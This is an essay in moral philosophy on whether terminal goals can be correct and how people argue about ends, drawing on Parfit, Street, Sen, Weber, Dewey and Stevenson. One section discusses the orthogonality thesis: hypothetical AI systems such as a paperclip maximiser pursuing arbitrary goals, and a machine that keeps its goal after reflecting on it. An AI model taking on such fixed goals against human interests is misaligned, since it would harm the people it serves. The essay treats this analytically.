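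There may also be no single thing that Max-Plus wants. Suppose he has to learn what it is like to be a monk and what it is like to be a gambler. If he lives as a monk first, gambling disgusts him. If he gambles first, he finds the monastery unbearably dull. He learns the same facts either way, but the order changes his advice to Max. David Sobel and Connie Rosati have both questioned whether one person could take in so many different lives and still give a single verdict on them. We could suppose he learns everything at once, but it isn't clear what that would be like or why Max should trust the person who came out of it.

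### Smith's stronger claim

Smith used the same kind of adviser in *The Moral Problem* (1994), but he thought all the advisers would agree. Suppose one person says there is a reason to keep promises in certain circumstances and another says there isn't. If each were talking only about what their own adviser would say, both could be right. Smith thought they were contradicting each other, so he concluded that the first person's claim means that *all* fully rational people would want us to keep our promises in those circumstances.

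People's tastes can still differ. If Ann likes wine and Bill likes beer, their tastes are part of their circumstances, so fully rational people can agree that Ann should go to the wine bar and Bill to the pub. But Smith needs to limit which tastes count as circumstances. If Max's love of counting grass counts too, everyone can agree that Max should count grass, and that Caligula should do whatever Caligula enjoys. Agreement would then be so easy to reach that Nadia couldn't use it to show that anyone ought to care about suffering.

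Unlike Williams, Smith did not think reasons were relative to each person. He accepted that if fully rational people would not converge on the same ends, there are no reasons of the kind we talk about, which would have left him with an error theory like Mackie's. He was optimistic that they would converge, because moral argument has sometimes produced wide agreement, for example that slavery is wrong, and because people who keep disagreeing often haven't reasoned well.

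Besides collecting facts, Smith's advisers try to make their desires more coherent by looking for a general desire that explains and justifies their particular ones. Suppose two people, Ida and Joel, each want to help a cousin, a neighbour and a colleague. Ida explains all three desires by a general desire to help people, so she comes to want to help strangers too. Joel explains them by a general desire to help people he knows, and has no desire to help strangers. Both started with the same desires and made them more coherent, but they ended up with different ones. We could ask them to choose the simpler general desire, but Max's desires are simpler than either of theirs, and it is hard to see why simplicity should settle what Joel owes to strangers.

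The agreement about slavery doesn't settle the matter either. Humans share most of their evolutionary history and many needs, so we would expect informed people to agree about a lot even if reason alone didn't require it. Philosophers have tried to find out what reason requires by imagining people with very strange desires and asking whether those people must be making a mistake.

### Agony on a future Tuesday

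Derek Parfit gave the best-known example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares in the ordinary way about his future pleasures and pains, except that he doesn't care at all about what will happen to him on any future Tuesday. Offered mild pain on Wednesday or an agonising operation on Tuesday, he chooses the operation. He knows that it will hurt far more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name in a calendar. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the agony as much as anyone would.

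Parfit thought this pattern of concern was irrational, because the fact that a pain will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. But the man has no false beliefs, and he is good at getting what he wants. If our reasons depended only on what we would want with full information and consistent desires, he would have good reason to book the operation for Tuesday. Parfit concluded that reasons can't depend only on that. On his view, what agony is like gives us a reason to avoid it, whether or not we care about it in advance.

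If Parfit is right, at least one terminal goal, avoiding one's own future agony, is correct whatever a person wants. This alone wouldn't help Nadia much, because someone who avoids his own agony every day of the week but doesn't care about anyone else's isn't making the mistake Parfit describes.

Sharon Street replied in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). Chappell explains in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that she saw two ways to fill in the story. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he happily books the operation, on Tuesday he desperately tries to escape it, and on Wednesday he is glad it is over. It is almost as if somebody else takes over his body each Tuesday, and his earlier self is plotting against that person. This is odd, but what seems wrong with it may be closer to cruelty than to a mistake in reasoning.

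In the other version, the man doesn't care about Tuesday pain even on Tuesdays. Street imagined a creature whose psychological cycle leaves him detached from his pain once a week, like a monk walking calmly over hot coals. If he doesn't suffer from pain on Tuesdays as he does on other days, it seems sensible for him to have his operations then.

Chappell objects that this is no longer Parfit's case. Street's creature could tell that it was Tuesday, even in a dungeon without a calendar, because he had stopped minding pain. His preference therefore depends on how pain feels, not on the name of the day. To restore the original case, Chappell offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. The Tuesday suffering will feel exactly as bad as it would on any other day, even if someone has to trick him into thinking it's Wednesday. He isn't really indifferent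 to suffering on Tuesdays if he chooses Wednesday, and he looks as irrational as Parfit said if he chooses Tuesday.

This is a good answer to Street's calmer version of the story, but it doesn't show what the man's mistake is, and Chappell appeals at the end to how irrational the choice seems. One possible explanation is that our ends shouldn't contain arbitrary exceptions, just as physicists would distrust a law of gravity that didn't hold on Tuesdays. We would then need to say which exceptions are arbitrary, and it is hard to do that without already having a view about what matters. A father who cares more about his own daughter than about the girl next door also makes an exception for one particular person, and few of us think he is irrational.

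### The ideally coherent Caligula

Street's defence of the Tuesday man is part of a wider theory she calls constructivism. According to her definition, quoted by Guardo in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, a consideration is a reason for someone to act if their judgment that it is a reason would survive scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgments about reasons. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, gives the example of Laura, who orders bluefin tuna without knowing that it is endangered. If she also thinks that people shouldn't eat endangered species, she is making a mistake by her own standards.

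The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a Caligula who wants to torture people for fun and whose values are perfectly coherent. This Caligula knows all the facts, has a vivid imagination and has thought the matter through. Street's theory implies that he has a reason to torture. Michael Bratman objected that this conflicts with what we ordinarily think about reasons, and many people would agree with him.

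*Objectivity and Truth* (2010), a summary of one of Street's later papers, sets out several of her replies. She argues that hardly any real person could meet the conditions, because perfectly coherent values are very difficult to have. If we managed to imagine this Caligula in full detail, his reasons might no longer seem so counterintuitive. And even if he has a reason to torture people, we don't share it, so we can condemn him and are entitled to stop him.

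Hopster adds that the real Caligula, who reportedly killed on a whim, was probably mistaken by his own standards. He also quotes Street's remark that a coherent Caligula would be "more like an interesting visitor from another planet than a human being". He describes an experiment by Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues in which people were less inclined to think someone must be wrong in a moral disagreement when one side came from a very different culture or from outer space. Hopster suggests that people might say the same about the coherent Caligula, though he notes that nobody had tested this case.

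These replies make Street's view easier to accept, since she can call Caligula cruel and lock him up. But Bratman's objection was about whether Caligula has a reason to torture people, and the rarity of such people doesn't affect that. Comparing him to an alien doesn't help much either, since most of us would also deny that an alien had a good reason to torture children. Street's case is stronger when she says we shouldn't put much trust in intuitions about a mind so unlike any we have met, but this also weakens the intuition that Parfit relied on.

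Hopster considers a further objection, from a 2015 paper by Jaeger, about people whose values change. A former member of the Ku Klux Klan now despises his old racism and thinks he was mistaken. Street's theory implies that he wasn't mistaken if his old values were coherent. Hopster replies that with more imagination and better information, the man would probably have found grounds in his own values to reject racism, in which case he was mistaken. If he had no such grounds, Hopster thinks his later self would be confused to criticise him for not finding any. But the man may instead think that the grounds he had were bad.

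Street accepts these consequences because she thinks the alternative is worse. Her argument, as Guardo sets it out, starts from the claim that evolution has greatly influenced what human beings value. If there are truths about value that don't depend on our attitudes, either evolution pushed our judgments towards them or it had nothing to do with them. If it had nothing to do with them, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our judgments were mostly true. If it pushed us towards them, we need to explain why. It is simpler to suppose that parents who valued their children's survival had more surviving children, whether or not they were right to value it.

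Someone who believes in independent truths about value can reply that Street's argument treats every coherent set of values as equally likely to be correct, and that we don't treat beliefs that way. A man could coherently believe that the earth began five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories, but we needn't consider his view as likely as ours. The reply is fair, but it depends on trusting some of our starting points, just as Caligula will trust his own.

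Street claimed that every possible set of values supports one conclusion, constructivism, because anyone who thinks about evolution will have to give up the idea that truths about value are independent of what people value. Guardo argues that this goes too far. Street's argument assumes certain standards of evidence, such as a preference for simpler scientific theories, and on her own view those standards bind only people whose other judgments support them. Guardo imagines a woman, Shannon, who thinks she shouldn't draw a conclusion from her evidence if it would make her severely depressed. Shannon could follow Street's reasoning up to the last step and still have no reason to accept the conclusion. Guardo adds that this hardly matters in practice, because the philosophers Street wants to convince accept the usual standards.

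Hopster draws a more moderate conclusion. He suggests that a moral judgment is more objective the more varied the points of view it follows from. "Don't torture people for fun" would then be highly objective, because it follows from nearly every set of human values, even if it doesn't follow from Caligula's. In this sense, Nadia's goal could be correct for almost everyone, but that wouldn't give Caligula a reason to adopt it.

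### Can intelligence go with any goal?

Philosophers have had much the same dispute about hypothetical artificial minds. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any terminal goal. By "intelligence" he meant roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. One of his examples is a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He also discussed Parfit's Tuesday man, but didn't decide whether the man was irrational, because he needed only the weaker claim that such a man could be intelligent.

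Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, defended the slightly narrower thesis that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any goal. He excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be an idiot, because an agent with that goal wouldn't stay intelligent for long. He also excluded goals so complicated that an agent would need years to check whether it was achieving them.

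Armstrong began with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that can pursue any utility function but would need more computing power than any real machine could have. He then asked us to imagine an agent with similar powers that tries to design a practical machine that shares its goal. If the agent could succeed, a practical machine with that goal is possible. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that for some goal, this designer would fail, and so would a whole society that worked on the problem for a million years.

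The thought experiment makes it hard to see what would stop the designer, though it doesn't prove that the designer would succeed. Armstrong gives more concrete grounds for thinking that nothing would stop it. Human beings have wanted an enormous range of things, and a machine that copied a human mind could want them too. People will also do almost anything as a means of staying alive, such as filling in forms or putting sharks into tanks, if someone holds a gun to their head, and the threat doesn't make them less intelligent. So Armstrong suggests a single machine in which one part checks whether the task is getting done and threatens to erase the other part if it isn't. The whole machine would then pursue the task intelligently, however pointless it was.

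Armstrong also argued against the claim that intelligent machines would all converge on a few goals. The claim implies that somebody who wanted to build a machine with a different goal would fail, even if she knew this could happen and did everything she could to prevent it. He quotes a commenter who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

A chess computer processes nothing but chess. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued that a generally intelligent machine would be different. They thought people who fear such machines use "intelligence" in two senses. When these people predict that machines will outdo us at everything, they mean general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to reflect on goals. When they say a machine could have any goal, they mean only skill at achieving it.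 On Müller and Cannon's view, a machine with general intelligence could ask itself whether paperclips were worth making.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician, replied that a machine might be able to examine its goal and still keep it. This seems right, and Williams's argument helps to explain why. The machine has to assess its goal by something it cares about. A person who cares about both her career and her children can judge each in light of the other. A machine that cares only about paperclips will check whether dropping the goal would produce more of them, and it will nearly always find that it wouldn't. To conclude otherwise, it would need a kind of reflection that doesn't start from its motives, and Müller and Cannon would have to show that an intelligent machine would have it.

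Some people on internet forums try to avoid the problem by arguing that a machine that knows of no goal it ought to pursue still can't rule out discovering one. They conclude that a rational machine should investigate, keep its options open and avoid doing anything irreversible in the meantime.

Suppose the machine thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that some undiscovered goal is correct. If it cares only about paperclips, it assigns no utility to achieving that goal, so in Yudkowsky's decision procedure the 1 per cent makes no difference. If it assigns positive utility to achieving whatever goal is correct, it should investigate, but then achieving the correct goal is already one of its terminal goals. The argument works better for a machine that is unsure what its own goals are, as people often are. That machine has a reason to find out, though it may discover that its goal is to make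 paperclips.

Armstrong's arguments concern what could exist, so they don't establish what is likely. Most people who build such machines may want them to care about human beings, and some goals may be much easier to build in than others, so a machine whose only goal is paperclips could be possible but very improbable.

Nor does the orthogonality thesis imply that no goal is correct. If a brilliant machine could spend a thousand years making paperclips, it might be making a terrible mistake the whole time. Parfit could say exactly this, since he thought that a person could be clever, consistent and well informed and still care about the wrong things. The thesis causes trouble only for someone who holds all of these claims together:

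- some terminal goal is correct, whatever anybody wants
- any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover which goal it is
- any mind that discovered this would pursue it

Three claims together imply that sufficiently intelligent minds would all pursue the correct goal: that some goal is correct, that such minds would discover it, and that discovering it would lead them to pursue it. A believer in orthogonality has to reject at least one of these claims, but can still accept that some goal is correct. A machine might lack the experience or the moral sense to discover that suffering is bad, or it might discover this and not care.

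Smith's view is also compatible with orthogonality if full rationality requires more than intelligence. He would then have to say what else it requires without building in the goals he hopes people will converge on. Even if every intelligent mind did converge, we would need to know why. If they all wanted the same thing because engineers had copied one successful design, their agreement would be no better evidence about what is worth wanting than the goals of a single one of them.

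## In what ways can a terminal goal be argued about?

Nobody has complete information or perfectly coherent desires, so people who argue about goals have to start from what they already believe and want. Several influential twentieth-century writers thought such arguments could change people's minds about means but not about ultimate values.

In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), the philosopher A. J. Ayer denied that people ever really argue about values. If one person calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice, Ayer thought each would try to show that the other had the facts wrong, for example about what thrift does to people. This often works, because people with a similar moral education tend to react to the same facts in the same way. We can also argue from a principle the other person already holds. But if they accept all our facts and reject our principles, Ayer thought we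 have no arguments left and so resort to abuse.

The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) set the same limit. He thought economists could often settle disagreements about means, but that people who disagree about ends can only fight ("thy blood or mine") or live and let live. He imagined a committee of Jeremy Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation. All of them, except perhaps Lenin, might agree on the effects of state regulation of interest rates, but they would not agree on whether charging interest is wrong.

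Charging interest is an odd example, because people who disagree about it may still have plenty to discuss. Some medieval theologians condemned it because they thought that money, unlike a field, produces nothing. Other people have condemned it because they think it ruins poor borrowers. An economist can challenge both claims.

Milton Friedman was more hopeful about policy in his 1953 essay on positive economics. He agreed that people "can ultimately only fight" over basic values, but he guessed that disinterested citizens in Western countries disagree about policies such as the minimum wage mainly because they predict different effects. In the 1990s, Victor Fuchs, Alan Krueger and James Poterba surveyed economists at leading American universities and found that the economists' values explained their views on the minimum wage better than their estimates of its effects did. This gives some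 reason to doubt Friedman's guess. Economists aren't typical citizens, but we would expect them to argue from predictions more than most people do.

Philippe Mongin (2018) examined Robbins's reasons for strictly separating ethics from economics, one of which was Hume's principle that no "ought" follows from an "is". Mongin thinks the principle is essentially irrelevant to such a strong conclusion. Even if it is true, people who argue about goals usually start with some "oughts" they already accept, and the principle doesn't determine how much they can derive from those.

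### "Would you still say that if...?"

In *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments*, Amartya Sen (1967) answered Ayer and Robbins without giving up noncognitivism. According to Putnam (2004) in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, Sen started from Hare's view that "capital punishment should be abolished" expresses agreement with the imperative "let us abolish capital punishment". Sen still wanted to show that people can give reasons for and against such judgments.

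Sen called a value judgment basic for a person if she would keep it no matter how her factual beliefs changed. Suppose somebody says that a country is better off whenever its national income rises. We can ask whether he would still say so if the poor had become much poorer. If he wouldn't, his judgment isn't basic, and we can argue about it by finding out what has happened to the poor.

One answer like this is enough to show that a judgment isn't basic. But Sen pointed out that nobody, not even the person who holds it, can show that a judgment is basic, because that would require checking every possible change in the facts. So when two people disagree about an end, neither can know that they have run out of arguments.

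Any particular argument may still fail. Bentham and Lenin might have argued for years and still disagreed about interest. Robbins could be right that argument can't settle some disputes, but he wasn't in a position to say which ones.

### A painless end to suffering

Suppose Nadia says that the most important goal is to minimize suffering, and that no fact could change her mind. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart published a case that challenges this goal. A ruler has a weapon that could kill everyone instantly and painlessly. Nobody would suffer afterwards, so firing it would reduce human suffering more than anything else he could do. Nadia imagines this and says he shouldn't fire it.

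By Sen's test, Nadia's judgment wasn't basic, even though she will never meet such a ruler. She might now say that reducing suffering comes first as long as nobody who wants to live dies. A friend then asks about a drug that would prevent grief by making people stop caring about each other. If Nadia doesn't want to put it in the water supply, she has to revise her judgment again, and she can't be sure this revision will be the last.

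Nadia no longer claims that reducing suffering always comes first, but she still wants less suffering for its own sake. Sen's test applies to judgments, and a person can keep a terminal goal after dropping the judgment that everyone should pursue it at any cost.

Nadia changed her mind because she also cares about people's lives and their attachments to each other. Someone who cared about neither could say that the ruler should fire, and Smart's case would give him no reason to reconsider. A philosopher who believes in correct goals might say that Nadia has noticed a truth about the value of life, and a sceptic would say that she has noticed one of her own attitudes, but the conversation would go the same way in either case.

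Hare used a different imagined case, in which people swap places. He thought that anyone who makes a moral judgment must apply it to everybody in the same situation, including himself. So a Nazi who says that Jews ought to be killed has to accept that he ought to be killed if he turns out to be Jewish. Most people would then withdraw the judgment, but Hare admitted that a fanatic might not. The argument relies on the Nazi's wish to live and his willingness to judge by a general rule, and it fails if he cares more about his ideal than about his life.

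### What Weber thought a discussion could achieve

The sociologist Max Weber gave a fuller account of arguments about values in a 1917 essay, which appears in English in *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*. He thought that people who discuss values can:

- trace someone's particular judgments back to consistent ultimate values
- work out what those values imply in other situations
- find out which means and side effects someone must accept to act on them
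- point out other values that she has overlooked and that conflict with hers

Weber thought such discussions were useful because people are often wrong about their own values as well as their opponents'. For example, a politician might support an absolute monarchy and later a radical democracy. He may always have wanted a powerful state and now think democracy is the better way to get one, even though his values seem to have changed.

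Weber didn't think discussion could show that anyone must accept an ultimate value. Manuel Knoll reads him as holding that values have no ultimate rational, philosophical or scientific grounding. Weber also didn't think a compromise was any more scientific than the positions on either side of it. If one person wants to tax inheritances at 100 per cent and another wants no tax, we can't use evidence to show that 50 per cent is right.

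### Ends that don't fit together

Robbins's best example of incompatible ends comes from monetary policy. When prices change abroad, a country that trades freely can't keep both its own prices and its exchange rate stable. Suppose a basket of goods costs £100 in Britain and $200 in America, a pound is worth $2, and goods move freely between the two countries. If American prices rise by 10 per cent, the basket costs $220 there. Britain can keep its price at £100 by letting the pound rise to $2.20, or it can keep the pound at $2 and let the price rise to £110.

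As Robbins made clear in a footnote, economists can show that two ends can't be achieved together, but that doesn't make it a mistake to value both. Economists can't tell us which one to give up unless both serve a further end. Stable prices and stable exchange rates usually do, so a government can ask which does more for employment, for example. Cepheus, who can save his kingdom only by sacrificing his daughter, can't make this kind of comparison if he values both for their own sake.

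Preferences can also conflict with each other. Suppose Ravi prefers knowledge to friendship, friendship to fame, and fame to knowledge, and will pay £10 to swap any of them for one he prefers. If he starts with knowledge, he will pay to swap it for fame, then fame for friendship, and then friendship for knowledge. He has spent £30 and is back where he started. Philosophers call this a money pump.

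The argument should worry Ravi if he minds wasting £30. But he can escape the circle by reversing any one of his three preferences. Knowledge comes first if he decides he prefers it to fame, friendship comes first if he decides he prefers it to knowledge, and fame comes first if he decides he prefers it to friendship. So he has to change a preference to be consistent, but he can put any of the three goals at the top.

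Robbins admitted that economics is useful only to people who want to choose with full knowledge and to pursue ends that can be achieved together. He thought there could be no argument with anyone who would rather act on impulse. So an appeal to consistency also relies on something the other person wants. It is no use against Max if he only wants to count grass, because he has no other end that could conflict with that one.

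### Unwelcome consequences

People often approve of a policy because they see only some of its effects. Robbins thought this was why so many voters supported tariffs. They could see that a tariff on wheat would help farmers, but not what it would do to everyone else.

A voter who learns that a tariff will make bread more expensive may turn against it, but only if she cares about the price of bread. Someone who wants the country to be able to feed itself during a war can agree with an economist about every effect of the tariff and still support it. Rosenberg, in *Facts and Values in the Human Sciences*, points out that if we oppose something because it won't work, we are also assuming that it is wrong to waste scarce resources. We easily overlook such assumptions when everyone shares them. The economist Prasanta Pattanaik (2019) says that the judgment that it is good for people to be healthier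 and better educated is still a value judgment, even if it is too obvious to state.

Weber's example of someone who isn't moved by consequences is a revolutionary syndicalist, who wants workers to take over industry by direct action such as a general strike. Weber thought a consistent syndicalist needn't change his mind even if we prove to him that his strike will fail, provoke a backlash and leave workers worse off. His ultimate aim is to keep alive certain attitudes he regards as sacred and to prove by acting on them that they are genuine, and a hopeless strike may be the only way to do this.

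Weber is right that the strike's failure doesn't refute this aim, but he may have let the syndicalist off too lightly. If solidarity with other workers is one of the attitudes the syndicalist holds sacred, we can ask how he reconciles it with making their lives worse. Weber himself recommended this kind of argument, which brings up a value the syndicalist may have overlooked. The syndicalist could still answer that he cares about feeling solidarity and not about what happens to anyone, though I doubt many syndicalists would want to say so.

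### Beliefs behind a goal

Someone can want a thing for its own sake and still have a false belief about what it is. Suppose Piotr organises a festival every spring solely to continue a custom that he believes his village has kept up for eight hundred years. Then a historian discovers that the tourist board invented the festival in 1962.

Piotr can no longer achieve his goal as he understood it, because there is no ancient custom to continue. The historian hasn't shown that ancient customs aren't worth keeping up. Her discovery also doesn't settle whether he should stop holding the festival, because he may find that he loves it anyway. If he does stop, it will be because the festival's age mattered to him.

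We can also argue about how somebody came to have a goal. Putnam quotes a later passage in which Sen describes people who have been poor and powerless for so long that they cut their desires down to what seems realistic. A woman who could never go to school may say she doesn't want to learn to read. If she comes to think she lost interest only because nobody would teach her, she may decide to take lessons.

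This is a good reason not to assume that people's stated goals settle what would be good for them. But a monk has trained himself to want very little, and he may be glad of it. To object to a goal because of its origin, we need to say what was wrong with the origin, and the person who holds the goal has to care about that. A woman who was kept out of school, for example, might resent having adjusted her hopes to suit the people who kept her out.

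### Working out what "a good life" is

Aristotle said in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we deliberate about what serves our ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, or an orator about whether to persuade. This sounds like Robbins's view, but it leaves more to deliberate about. The Greek phrase for what we deliberate about means something like "the things towards the ends", which can include parts of an end as well as causes of it. Helping the needy, for example, is part of living morally.

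Many of our ends are too vague to act on until we have decided what would count as achieving them. Aurel Kolnai argued in 1962 that people deliberate about ends, and David Wiggins developed the idea in the 1970s. His examples were wanting a good life, a satisfying profession, an interesting holiday or an amusing evening. Someone who wants an amusing evening usually knows how to buy theatre tickets but hasn't yet worked out what would amuse her. She can think of a more specific plan, imagine what it would be like, and change it if it isn't what she wanted.

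Philosophers call this specifying an end. Henry Richardson gave a careful account of it in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). Roughly, one end specifies another if it adds some detail, such as how, when or for whom, and if anything that achieves it also achieves the original end.

Suppose Hanna retires from nursing and wants a good life. She first takes this to mean a restful life, and spends a month in the garden. She has no trouble resting, but she comes to think that this isn't what she meant by a good life. She then tries looking after her grandson three days a week, and decides that a good life, for her, is one in which somebody needs her. Being needed is part of the life she wants, so she has done more than find a better means to it.

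Hanna has learned or decided something important about her goal, but she hasn't tested whether a good life is worth having. She may have rejected rest because she also wanted to be useful, which is a separate end. She may have discovered what she had meant by "a good life" all along. Or her goal may have been indefinite until she made it definite by choosing. It is hard to tell which of these happened, even for Hanna.

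People can also specify the same end in incompatible ways. Weber's example is justice, which some people think requires giving the most talented people great opportunities. Others, like the French revolutionary Babeuf, think talented people already have an unfair advantage, so they shouldn't be allowed to profit from it. Both sides can say they are specifying what justice means, but a society can't satisfy both. Weber thought no ethical theory could decide between them.

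Richardson thought we could do better by looking for the specification that fits best with our other ends and principles. This helps us notice when we are making excuses. A rich man who wants to help people in need might decide that, in his case, this means members of his golf club who have fallen on hard times. Those people are in need, so his choice satisfies the conditions for a specification. But if he also believes that the worst off should come first, his choice conflicts with that principle. If he has no such belief, we may still disapprove of his choice, but we can't show that he has specified his end badly by his own standards.

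Specification comes closest to testing a terminal goal when no specification is acceptable to the person who holds it. Suppose a student wants to be a great man. He considers being powerful, being famous and being remembered after his death, finds that he doesn't want any of them, and gives up the goal. He might do this even if none of them conflicts with anything else he wants. He has found out that the goal appealed to him only while it was vague, which Williams's methods of deliberation allow. But another student might consider being powerful just as carefully and want it even more.

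Some goals leave little room for this kind of reasoning. Max's goal is already quite precise, though he may have to decide whether clover counts.

### Burning down the house to roast the pig

The American philosopher John Dewey argued in *Theory of Valuation* (1939) that we evaluate ends and means together. Suppose I think of an end, then reject it as bad because I work out that it would take too long or cause trouble later. On Dewey's account, I have judged the end by investigating its means and consequences, so we can't treat ends as fixed before we think about how to reach them.

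Dewey illustrated this with Charles Lamb's comic story about the invention of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside. The owners scorch their fingers on the pigs, put their fingers in their mouths and discover a delicious taste. From then on, they build houses, shut pigs inside and burn the houses down. Dewey thought this would be perfectly sensible if an end's value didn't depend on what it takes to achieve it.

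The story doesn't show that anyone should revise the end, since the pork is as good as ever. The villagers are foolish because they also want houses to live in and time for other things, and they could satisfy all these ends by building an oven. Similarly, when we say that an end would take "too long", we mean that we have other uses for the time.

The same point counts against Robbins's idea that we can look for the most economical means to an end without evaluating anything. In *Ethics and the Science of Economics* (2011), Amos Witztum argues that such analysis is less neutral than it appears, which fits Schurz's concession that calling a means the best is itself an evaluation. For example, a villager who enjoys building houses and doesn't mind sleeping outdoors loses very little by burning one down.

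Dewey had a better case in *Educational Values*, a chapter of his book *Democracy and Education* (1916). He thought that students should at some point enjoy every subject for its own sake, arithmetic as much as poetry. A student who has never enjoyed arithmetic will get less out of it later, when she needs it for something else. People often start doing something as a means and come to want it for its own sake, as when a man takes up running to lose weight and keeps running after he has lost it.

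This is true, and it matters because it means people can acquire new terminal goals by pursuing old ones. But wanting something as a means still differs from wanting it for its own sake, just as being a mother differs from being a daughter, even though one woman can be both. It also doesn't show that the runner's new goal is correct, since someone who starts gambling to pay off his debts may also come to love gambling for its own sake.

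Dewey also thought we could observe what people value. In a passage McDonald quotes, he measures how much someone values an end by how carefully she obtains and uses the means to it, not by what she says about it. If Nadia often talks about suffering but never checks whether the charities she supports do any good, we can reasonably doubt that reducing suffering matters to her as much as she thinks. Her behavior is good evidence of what she wants, but not of whether it is worth wanting.

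Some philosophers have built on Dewey's work to argue that inquiry can verify values themselves. Silk (2018), in *Evaluation and Value Management in Science*, treats values as judgments about how to solve problems, which we can test by seeing whether the problem goes away. This works well for many values people apply at work. If a hospital values punctuality because patients were missing their operations, it can find out whether punctuality helps. But this tests punctuality against a further end, treating the patients. People can also disagree about whether something is a problem. For example, Max doesn't see his grass-counting as a problem, although his family may.

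Eames's *The Cognitive and the Noncognitive* describes a related difficulty for one way of reading Dewey. If all valuing is immediate, as when we simply enjoy a taste, Dewey's theory seems to become a kind of subjectivism. If valuing consists entirely of reasoning, the theory seems to become a form of idealism in which the reasoning has nothing to be about.

A follower of Dewey could answer that we don't need a starting point that is beyond question. The philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea and can replace any plank while standing on the others. We could revise our goals in the same way, testing each against the rest, and no goal would be permanently safe from criticism. I think this is a fair description of how thoughtful people change their goals. But two people could revise all their goals this way and end up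 with very different ones, and Max, who has only one goal, has no others to test it against.

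## When people still differ about ends, what are they disagreeing about?

Two sisters, Asha and Beth, have inherited a field. Asha says they ought to plant apple trees in it, and Beth says they ought not to. If Finlay is right that every "ought" relates an action to an end, Asha may mean that planting serves the end of having a good crop, and Beth may mean that leaving the field wild serves the end of protecting its nightingales. Both claims can be true, as when Tom and Eve used "right" differently, but the sisters still disagree.

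Moore pressed this difficulty in 1922, and many philosophers have thought it refutes any theory on which people use the same moral sentence to say different things. *Disagreement and the Semantics* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) describes the usual argument, which starts from the premise that two speakers genuinely disagree and concludes that they must mean the same thing by their words. This works only if people can't disagree without making incompatible claims, and some ordinary disagreements don't seem to involve incompatible claims.

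### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

Two friends plan to have dinner together, and one wants to go to a restaurant the other dislikes. They may have no conflicting beliefs about the food, the prices or each other's tastes. Stevenson (1963), in *Facts and Values*, called this disagreement in attitude. It occurs when one person favours something, another disfavours it or favours it less, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude alone. The two attitudes can't both be satisfied, whereas in a disagreement in belief, such as a dispute between doctors about what caused an illness, the two beliefs can't both be true.

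People can also disagree in belief *about* attitudes. If one person thinks most voters will favour a new tax and another thinks they won't, their beliefs conflict even if both hate the tax. Stevenson compared this to two people who have opposed beliefs about head colds without having opposed head colds.

Stevenson used the distinction to argue against a definition he attributed to Thomas Hobbes, on which "this is good" means "I desire this". If Asha says that planting is good and Beth says it isn't, then on this definition each is reporting her own desires, and the two reports don't contradict each other. On Stevenson's own view, Asha is trying to get Beth to favour the orchard, and Beth is resisting.

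Most moral arguments involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. In Stevenson's example, a union representative says that a company ought to pay its workers more, and the company's representative says it ought not to. They may have different beliefs about the cost of living or how much the company can afford. But Stevenson thought their disagreement in attitude dominates the argument in two ways. It determines which facts are relevant, so the union will dismiss the fact that wages were far lower fifty years ago, because that won't change anybody's mind about wages now. It also determines when the argument ends. If the company comes to favor the higher wage, the union will stop arguing about the cost of living, even if the two sides still disagree about it.

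Stevenson was probably right about when such arguments end, but his test counts too much as relevant. Suppose the company's negotiator would favour the rise if he learned that a rival he detests opposes it. This information would change his attitude, so it is relevant by Stevenson's test, yet it doesn't seem to be a reason to pay the workers more. Stevenson could answer that calling it a bad reason is a value judgment, on which the two sides might also disagree. That answer is consistent, but it means that his theory only describes what moves people in an argument and gives no account of what ought to move them.

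### How a fact can change an attitude

Stevenson thought that facts affect moral arguments by changing people's attitudes, just as a child who wants to touch a glowing coal stops wanting to when he learns that it will burn him. He also thought that reasons support moral judgments much as they support commands. If I say "close the door" and add "we'll catch cold", I have given you a reason to close it, but not premises from which "close the door" follows.

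Beth might tell Asha that the field floods every winter, and Asha, who wants a crop, might stop wanting an orchard there. Someone who wanted apple trees to drown could accept the same fact and plant them.

Stevenson thought that agreement on the facts would often lead people to agree in attitude, but that nothing guarantees this. He imagined two people who know all the consequences of a public dole and still disagree about whether it would be good, perhaps because one is sympathetic by nature and the other is cold, or because one is poor and unemployed and the other is rich. Neither needs to have made a mistake in logic or overlooked evidence.

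He didn't claim to know how common such cases are. He thought it useful to assume that people who agree on all the facts will come to agree in attitude, because this keeps them looking for errors in their beliefs. But he saw no evidence that such agreement was even probable. Sen's point that nobody can show a value judgment to be basic is another reason to keep looking.

### Persuasion, compromise, separation and coercion

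An argument about values often moves from a particular case to more general principles. According to Feigl's essay *De principiis non disputandum…?* (1981), it usually ends when someone appeals to a principle that they, at least, consider indisputable. If the other person rejects it, the disagreement may continue. Franco writes that Feigl thought people could then settle it only by "persuasion, compromise, separation or coercion".

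Suppose Asha and Beth now agree about the soil, the birds and the price of apples, but still want different things. Beth might take Asha to the field at dawn to hear the nightingales, hoping that she will come to love them. They might instead plant half of the field. Asha might sell Beth her share and buy land elsewhere, or have the trees planted while Beth is abroad. Only the first option is an attempt to change what Asha wants for its own sake. The others change who controls the field or what happens to it, and can leave both sisters' terminal goals as they were.

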